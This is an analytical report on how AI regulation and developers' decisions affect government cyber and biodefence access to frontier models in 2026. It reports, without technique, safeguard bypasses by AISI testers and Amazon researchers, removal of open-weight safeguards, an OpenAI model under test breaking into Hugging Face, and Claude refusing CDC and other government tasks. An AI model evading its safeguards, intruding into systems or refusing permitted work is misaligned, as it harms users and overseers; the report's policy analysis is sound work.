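# AI regulation and government access to models for defence: cyber and biological risks compared

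## What regulation prevents and what government access provides

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Those available in 2026 can find exploitable flaws in software and help a scientist plan work on a virus, and both skills are useful to attackers and defenders. Developers and governments have introduced safeguards and rules meant to keep those skills from attackers. But the rules can also block government cyber agencies and public health laboratories, which want to use the models for protective work.

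In 2026 the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs jointly with the science ministry, held weekly sessions in which officials used frontier models to search the government's public source code for weaknesses. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes one flaw in the code behind an important digital service. Any outsider could post a specially structured comment on a proposed change to the code, and an automated system would run whatever commands it contained. To confirm that such a flaw is real, a defender has to work out what a hostile comment would look like and what it would give its writer, possibly access tokens and then control of the repository, which is the same information an attacker would ask a model for.

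The other request comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research site that designs and evaluates possible treatments for emerging biological threats. The laboratory is studying how AI tools can help with this work under an OpenAI programme for GPT-Rosalind, the company's model for life-science research. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced the programme. To find out whether a treatment will remain effective against a pathogen, a scientist has to ask what makes the pathogen dangerous and which changes would make it resistant to the drug, and these questions would be alarming if they came from a stranger.

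People who work in the two fields describe a similar overlap between attack and defence. Anne Neuberger, a cyber security expert quoted by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), says the first steps of exploiting a network and of defending it "look exactly the same". Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind a vaccine. The difference is who is asking and what they have permission to do, both of which are hard to tell from the text of a request.

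### Terms

The models that count as "frontier" change over time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did in the spring of 2026, and by October Google's Gemini 4 Argon did too. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* separates general-purpose models from biological design tools, which can be fairly small models trained on genetic or structural data and can still design working viruses that infect bacteria. The frontier label doesn't cover these tools, and a rule that applies only to the largest general models would miss them.

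Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other means open to them. Active Site, an American non-profit, gave 153 people with minimal experience in biology a set of laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Some had AI models to help them and the rest had only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that four people in the first group and five in the second completed the core tasks, so the trial found no significant uplift. The same article reports that novices with models scored 28% on a test of virology troubleshooting, while leading experts averaged 22%. These scores do not measure uplift, because they do not show how the novices would have done without models.

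Defenders get uplift as well, and measuring it requires comparing their results with and without the models. The British sessions produced 407 findings across nine government organisations for only £13,000 in model fees. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre gives no figure for the same teams working without the models, but it says the models traced flaws across the boundaries between services, which traditional scanners cannot do.

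Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and account monitoring meant to stop a released model from helping with harmful tasks. In practice they mostly make misuse harder. By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, could get past the protections of every system it had tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. However, finding a general bypass took its testers minutes on one generation of models and several hours on a later one.

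An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so its developer can no longer enforce safeguards. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, says her team found that the safeguards on such models were trivial and cheap to remove, and that the models were comparable in capability to frontier models. Defenders can also benefit from open-weight models. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CEPA recounts that the safeguards on commercial frontier models blocked the company's attempts to investigate, and that it turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines.

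### The ladder of stringency

Regulation of these models can go further or less far, and five steps mark the distance.

1. Reporting duties oblige firms to tell the government about certain events. British ministers plan to amend a cyber security bill so that organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports.
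2. Required testing obliges a developer to measure a model's dangerous abilities, or to let an outside body do so, before release. A rule might demand a trial of whether the model helps novices to grow a virus.
3. Required safeguards oblige a developer to make the model refuse, filter or flag certain requests. AI developers already block suspicious biological queries under their own policies, and a rule at this step would turn the practice into a duty.
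4. Restricted release limits a model to approved users. Anthropic did this by choice in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to more than 40 companies and other organisations. A government could order the same, or draw up the list of users itself.
5. Prohibition forbids a model, or one way of releasing it, to everyone. A ban on publishing the weights of models trained on virus data would be an example.

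Most of these ideas are older than the models that now make them urgent. In 2024, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, covered several of them in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*: continuous monitoring and evaluation, staged release to more and more users, licences for firms that receive a model's weights, and bans on distributing weights widely. Its officials thought that monitoring would give the government time to build expertise, at some expense to companies and the taxpayer. Bans might keep dangerous tools from hostile actors, but they would also slow safety research, and the risk would persist if other countries with capable developers did not adopt them too. NTIA was writing only about open weights. In 2026 the most contested models are hosted by their developers, who can switch them off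 for individual customers, so a ban on wide distribution is far easier to enforce than it was for a file anyone could copy.

Later sections use the ladder to measure how far regulation goes. It ranks rules by how much they take away from users, which only roughly matches what defenders lose. At the first two steps, defenders keep access to a model, though testing may delay it. From the third step on, they may lose some of the model's answers and, at higher steps, the model itself. A slow testing regime could still hinder a cyber agency more than light safeguards would.

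### Kinds of access

Testing access lets a government body measure what a model can do, often before release. Operational access lets a government or its contractors use a model for defensive work. Getting one does not guarantee the other. In April 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing Mythos Preview and the National Security Agency was using it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian cyber defence agency, which helps to secure everything from banks to power plants, had received a briefing on the model but had no access to it. Defense One (2026) reported that CISA got full access around June, though the White House had still not set clear terms for its use.

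Britain's AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Test results show a government what threats to expect, but they do not patch a hospital's servers. AISI's access was also fragile. The Trump administration later blocked testers outside the United States from frontier models, though AISI had resumed its work by October, as Infosecurity Magazine reports.

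Access also differs by the version of the model provided. Ordinary access gives an agency the same version as any customer, including its refusals and filters, while access with reduced safeguards gives verified users a version that refuses less. Several developers run programmes that vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities, and OpenAI reviews requests from government and public-health teams for access to GPT-Rosalind. Testers and operators can each need either version.

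| Task | Kind of access | Version likely to suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how well safeguards hold | Testing | Ordinary |
| Measuring what a model could do for an attacker who gets past them | Testing | Reduced safeguards |
| Scanning code for likely flaws, drafting patches | Operational | Ordinary, in most cases |
| Confirming that a flaw is exploitable, analysing a live intrusion | Operational | Reduced safeguards |
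| Summarising literature, modelling an outbreak, planning a response | Operational | Ordinary, in most cases |
| Designing countermeasures to a dangerous pathogen, screening DNA orders for novel threats | Operational | Reduced safeguards |

The last column is a judgement based on what each task involves. For intrusions, the supporting evidence is the Hugging Face case. For biology, OpenAI lists work its partners want to do, such as screening mutant enzymes and characterising new threats at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, but it doesn't report any request that a public model had refused. The need for reduced safeguards in biology is therefore plausible, but so far less well documented than for intrusions.

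Not every defensive task needs the strongest model. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well when used within a well-designed process, and that the best findings still depended on human expertise. An agency that loses access to the leading model may therefore scan code almost as well without it. The Centre's conclusion does not show how much the agency would lose in confirming exploits or responding to an attack already under way.

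### Who does the defending

Government agencies do the most visible work in cyber security. In Britain's latest figures, a government pilot called Project Dromos had found more than 1,300 vulnerabilities across 18 departments by 1 December 2026, according to CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*; the government says it has fixed all the critical ones. But banks, power companies and software firms run most of the systems that an attacker would want, and they have to do their own repairs. Cyber Shield, the NCSC's plan for automated national defence, is based on that division of responsibility. The NCSC will supply the core platform and data while industry builds the defensive tools, as techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* explains. The AI agents will act under the authority of each organisation they protect, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber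 Shield'*.

Biological defence is just as scattered. Infobae's *Reino Unido creará un laboratorio de bioseguridad con IA* (2026) names three British public bodies that lead the response to biological risks: the health security agency, the animal and plant health agency, and the defence science laboratory. In October 2026 the government added an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will work on early detection, vaccines and treatments. The state is contributing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million, mostly in computing and model credits, along with trusted access to their models, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the official text. Two thirds of the lab's launch backing could therefore come from two American companies whose models the US government can regulate. OpenAI's programme also includes a firm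 that screens orders for synthetic DNA and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development.

"Government access" can include access by contractors, private infrastructure operators, and allied governments and their laboratories, as well as by officials. A rule that exempted all US federal employees could still cut off a water company or a British vaccine team from a model it was using.

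### The question

At what level of regulation would further tightening do more to weaken defence than to prevent harm, and does that level differ between cyber security and biology?

Each new increment of regulation should be judged against the rules already in force, because a set of rules can do good overall while its latest addition does harm. Suppose a country already requires safeguards and is considering whether to confine a model to approved users. The new limit would stop some attacks that the safeguards would have let through, though these may be few if attackers can switch to another model. It would also leave some flaws unpatched and delay some vaccines, because some defenders would not be on the approved list. Both effects are changes in the amount of harm, so they can in principle be compared using a simple formula.

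Experts differ on how much to restrict AI models and where to focus defence. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has tested chatbots for dangerous advice, thinks the safeguards one company added after his tests are insufficient, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Other scientists in the same article worry that tighter limits on biology would hold back drug discovery and other medical advances. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for CEPA, expects sophisticated attackers to obtain capable models whatever the rules, so he prioritises defenders' access. Guerra, at RAND, favours managed access over blanket prohibition, with the most powerful tools reserved for users verified as legitimate. A bioengineering researcher, in War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, would base defence mainly on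 the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses.

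## How a government can lose access to a model

In 2025 and 2026 several governments lost the use of a model, got it late, or had it refuse their requests, and in most of these cases no AI rule was responsible. The causes included a company's caution, a contract dispute and an informal request from the White House. Counting every case as an effect of regulation therefore overstates how much regulation hinders defenders.

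| Route to loss of access | Main example | Who decided | Was AI regulation the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule with no exemption for defenders | US export order on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Yes |
| Safeguards that refuse defenders' requests | US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 2025 | Developer | No, though a law could require the same safeguards |
| A developer withholds or delays a model | EU and Mythos, April to September 2026 | Anthropic, later the White House too | Not on present evidence |
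| A supplier state withholds a model from allies | UK AI Security Institute, September to October 2026 | White House | Only in a loose sense: it was a request, not a rule |
| A dispute over terms of use | Anthropic and the Pentagon, from February 2026 | President and Defense Secretary | No, the government used procurement law |
| Slower progress at home | None documented | Lawmakers | Yes, if it happens |

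Relaxing a rule can restore access only if that rule caused the loss, so the last column matters more to a policymaker than the number of items listed.

### Rules and refusals

The export order is the clearest case of a rule causing a government to lose access. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched the models off for every customer. The next section covers this episode.

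Refusals are a less dramatic and probably more common way to lose access. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work. This is some evidence that public health agencies need versions with reduced safeguards, but it's hard to say how much work the refusals held up without knowing what the prompts were.

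Anthropic had adopted those safeguards voluntarily, so it could adjust them for one customer once it learned of the problem. If a law required the same safeguards, the company would need legal permission to make that adjustment. Legally required safeguards can therefore cause the same initial refusals as voluntary ones but take much longer to adjust.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department had access to a separate version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. Anthropic's terms of use for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In the autumn of 2025, the department asked for a contract that would permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous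 warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced the designation soon afterwards.

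The directive also affected agencies that had no part in the dispute over weapons and surveillance, including departments responsible for civilian cyber security and public health. The US District Court for the Northern District of California lists what they did over the following days. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, ordered Anthropic's tools blocked for all its users. The Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent, announced that it would disable Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work it funded that used Anthropic's models. Treasury, State, Veterans Affairs and several others also cut or suspended access.

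Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and on 27 August ruled largely in the company's favour. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the designation did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. The evidence showed that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it.

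In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, voting two to one on 25 September to uphold a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Under this statute the government did not have to show malice. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. The judges also cited times the model had refused government tasks, even though Anthropic had since resolved those refusals.

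That ruling still stood in late November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant this one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

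For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other agencies can use it. Contractors may have to identify where they use Anthropic's products in their government work, report this, and stop using them if the department tells them to. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks it is unsettled how far these duties extend into a contractor's ordinary business.

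The government never completely stopped using Anthropic's models. According to news reports cited by Judge Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos around mid-April, while the White House budget office worked on procedures for other agencies. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so one branch of the department was adopting Anthropic's strongest cyber model while the department's lawyers defended the designation in court. CISA later got Mythos too, and use of Claude Gov continued after the designation. It is less clear how quickly each civilian agency resumed using Claude after the March injunction.

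The dispute falls outside the ladder of stringency for AI regulation, because it involved no rule about dangerous capabilities and the government wanted fewer restrictions on the model. But the appeals ruling could affect later regulation. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and a law requiring safeguards would oblige every developer to do the same. On a broad reading of the ruling, the Pentagon could then exclude a company for complying with that law, unless the law also provided for a less restricted government version.

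### The interruption of British testing

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior official said the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

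Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations, and it said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a fuller Greek account of the Politico report, reports that the companies had to choose between withholding their models from a well-resourced testing body and risking annoying the White House. OpenAI had less to decide because the institute had already tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

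The interruption was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the reversal followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

The better-sourced accounts describe the original measure as a request, although LBC calls it a ban. A formal ban would have had a text, a legal basis and perhaps a route of appeal. Britain had none of these and regained access because a minister persuaded decision-makers in Washington. A smaller ally with less influence might have waited much longer.

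The official's reason has some logic. If a new model can find flaws in American systems, the US government would like to fix them before more people can look. But a testing institute is not a likely attacker, and giving it early access adds to the danger only if the model or the findings leak. Withholding access avoids that small risk but loses an experienced second tester. The harm to British defence was probably modest too, since the request concerned testing before release and did not affect the models that officials were already using to scan government code. If the restriction had lasted through several generations of models, British defenders would have had to prepare for attacks by systems that their own government had never examined.

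### The EU and Mythos

No EU body received Mythos Preview in April 2026, and European officials feared that attackers would have similar tools before European defenders did. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction", and that it made preparation more urgent.

In May OpenAI offered European institutions and companies access to GPT-5.5 as a substitute, under its EU Cyber Action Plan, as Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue* reports. Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA were among the first European firms to use it. On the British institute's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 had passed 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, and both had completed one of its simulated multi-step attacks. These results suggest that a European defender with GPT-5.5 was not far behind an American one with Mythos,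 though the tests measured attacking ability and don't prove that the two models are equally good at repairing a bank's software.

Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, in late May. The European Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June, when the terms were still open. One sensitive point was what access to EU systems Anthropic would receive in return, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that months of argument followed over the type and scope of ENISA's access, and that the White House's restrictions on foreign use of Anthropic's models further complicated the talks. On 10 September the Commission said that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Selected partners had received the model three months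 earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, the newest version.

### Whether strict rules drive developers away

The EU waited five months for access to a model that some American firms had from the start. The case offers little evidence that the EU's AI law, the most extensive of any large market, caused the delay.

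Caution about who should hold a dangerous model explains Anthropic's first list better than a wish to avoid European regulators does. The list left out almost every organisation outside the United States, including those in countries with much lighter rules than the EU's. It also left out CISA, the main American cyber defence agency. OpenAI faced the same European law and offered a comparable model within weeks. Raconteur suggests that regulation encouraged the offer, because the EU was deciding whether to place ChatGPT under stricter rules for very large search engines and OpenAI had reason to improve relations.

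The claim is more convincing if it is limited to the body that enforces the rules. RUSI observes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. The AI Office enforces the AI Act, so a developer that shows it a model may be handing over evidence for a later case. Britain's institute has no such powers, and its access has depended on voluntary cooperation. If RUSI is right, strict rules may make developers less willing to cooperate with the enforcer but have little effect on their cooperation with a cyber agency such as ENISA. A government can reduce the problem by having separate bodies test models and enforce the rules.

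Developers have delayed other AI products in Europe and blamed regulation. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, and it released them there the following spring. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. It was then arguing with data-protection authorities over training on users' posts. Apple's complaint was about competition law and Meta's was mostly about privacy. Neither concerned rules on dangerous capabilities, and neither product was meant for a government's defensive work. Companies also have an interest in blaming laws they want to weaken.

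Developers sometimes stay away from strict jurisdictions, but the documented examples are consumer and general-purpose products. There is no proof that they do the same with models used in defence, though they could, particularly if a law made developers heavily liable for supplying a less restricted version to a government.

### Whether regulation weakens defence by slowing developers at home

A different argument applies to the few countries that have frontier developers, above all the United States. The argument is that testing, paperwork and legal risk slow domestic developers, while foreign rivals that do not face the same rules keep going. The country's defenders mostly use domestic models, so after a few years they have weaker tools than they would have had, and hostile states have better ones. On this view, even a rule that exempts every defender does damage, because an exemption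 cannot give defenders models that developers have not built.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that a country gains only illusory benefits from giving up safety rules to win a technological race, an idea he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that leads in AI do not last, citing the measured gap between the best American and Chinese systems, which shrank from about 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that deregulation does not reliably speed up innovation, since clear rules reduce uncertainty and uncertain liability can paralyse firms. In his view, unregulated models directly weaken security by giving adversaries tools for information warfare and making bioweapons accessible to more people.

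Abiri's best point is that leads are short, but this can also be an argument against delay. If a country is only six months ahead, a rule that delays its developers by three months halves its lead. A few months can matter for cyber defence, because defenders may need that long to find and repair the worst flaws before attackers have a similar model. Abiri would answer that safety rules protect a country for years, whereas the lead will disappear anyway. That is persuasive about the race as a whole, but less so about a hospital with unpatched servers this winter.

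A rule's effect on defence depends largely on whether it slows training or public release. Delaying training holds up everyone, including defenders, while delaying release gives defenders a longer head start if they already have the model. A company might complain of lost months in either case. Most measures on the regulatory ladder, from required testing to restricted release, affect release. They could also slow development by reducing a developer's revenue, but nobody has shown an effect large enough to leave a government's defenders with inferior models.

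The argument also assumes that defence is limited by the quality of the best model. Britain's code-scanning sessions suggest that skilled staff and a good process often matter more. The American agencies that lost access to models in 2026 did so because of a procurement dispute and an export order, even though American developers were leading the field.

### Countries that import their models

Most governments have no frontier developer at home and cannot control how fast frontier models advance. They can buy access, negotiate guarantees of continued access, or try to build their own models. The events of 2026 have made this choice more pressing. RUSI concluded from the June export order that allied users could lose a frontier model overnight if the United States chose to cut them off.

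Buying access is by far the cheapest option, because the fees for using a model are tiny compared with the cost of training one. Buying from more than one company also protects a government against a single company's decisions, as the EU found when OpenAI stepped in, but not against the supplier state. The September request covered both OpenAI and Anthropic, so using both would have made a government no safer than using one.

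A guarantee might be a notice period in a contract, a promise by the company to resist an order to cut off service, or an agreement between governments. Microsoft has told European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend operations in Europe. Such a promise offers some protection, but courts are slow and a company under pressure from its own government is not in a strong position. RUSI would prefer common standards for access across the industry, so that developers could point to an agreed rule when a government pressured them individually, though these standards might not withstand pressure from a determined White House.

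Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can also request documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. These powers are set out in published law, so they are more secure than Britain's voluntary arrangement. However, they provide access only for testing, and they are of little use against a developer that keeps its newest model off the European market. No such provision obliges a company to let ENISA use a model for defensive work.

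In theory, building a national model would remove the dependence. In Britain, a group that includes the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced what it calls a fully sovereign frontier model, and the Commission has proposed measures to expand European computing infrastructure. Narayan, who had just recovered access to American models, was due to argue in October that Britain should develop more of its own technology. RUSI doubts that such projects will produce real independence. They take years, and a national model well behind the frontier would leave defenders exposed to attackers who use better ones.

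Instead of buying access or building its own model, a government can use an open-weight model, many of which are Chinese. Singapore's national programme, for example, builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Once a government has its own copy, no foreign official or company can switch it off. In June 2026 Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* put Chinese open models less than twelve months behind the frontier, although RUSI thinks closed models keep an advantage in the hardest work of exploiting flaws. But attackers can download the same file on the same day, so open weights give a country no head start and are better as a backup than as a first choice.

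Most importing countries should probably buy the best models available from several companies, and keep an open-weight model installed and tested in case they lose access. The open-weight model would handle routine scanning reasonably well but would be weaker at confirming difficult exploits. The case for biological work is harder to judge, because developers' promises of trusted access, like those OpenAI and Anthropic have made to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, are recent and no supplier state has yet interrupted them.

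## The June 2026 US order that took two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which the company says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cyber work. On 12 June, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

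### From release to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the White House heard about the finding on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call about something else. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

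Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, says that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

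In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade Anthropic to give either model to any foreign national without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reasons, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The rule still allowed Americans to use the models, but they lost access too, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals in the United States, such as a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle, and cut off Americans abroad. Mythos 5 had few customers, all of them organisations Anthropic had vetted for defensive work, but they employ foreigners too, and Anthropic probably did not know which of their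 staff were foreign nationals. A licensing rule therefore had the effect of a prohibition, the top step of the ladder.

### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and kept the controls on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A source in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026) said that more than 100 companies and institutions had access. This restricted release to government-approved users replaced the prohibition on Mythos 5 but lasted only four days, so it offers almost no evidence about how a control with a working exemption would affect defence.

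The Commerce Department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said the department had evaluated the risks of diversion "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to major new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

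The new classifier blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one did, so defenders got back a slightly less useful tool. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this model could identify the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had identified, so the change probably does little to hinder either defenders or attackers.

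The government continued to influence releases after the order ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence but was still coordinating with officials on giving Mythos 5 to more partners in the US and abroad. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners.

### The legal instrument

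The June order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, and the bureau does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the bureau had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. It had never used one to control access to an AI model.

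Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two provisions behind the order:

- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

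The military-intelligence provision applies to particular countries, but the order also covered British and Japanese users. Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person. The provision on emerging technologies has a procedural problem. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process the statute requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

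It is also doubtful whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable. The user sends and receives text, while the model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. The bureau said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

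To cover foreigners inside the United States, the government relies on the idea of a "deemed export": releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The government could argue that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it, because a rival can train its own model on the answers to a huge number of questions, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* offers a good reply. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. If the possibility of that laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release of controlled technology, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make giving access to a model one either.

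Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include tools for cyberattacks, so some of a model's answers might be controlled. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers, which weakens this theory.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. The threat of another letter remains useful to the government. Kessler told the committee that companies know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for early government review. President Trump had set up that process by executive order on 2 June.

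### The security professionals' letter

On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories by that evening, Cybersecurity Dive reported 76 by Monday morning, and an Associated Press report in Newsday soon put the number above 100. The signatories argued that the order deprived defenders of the best models, that attackers could get the same help elsewhere, and that the risk was too small to justify the loss.

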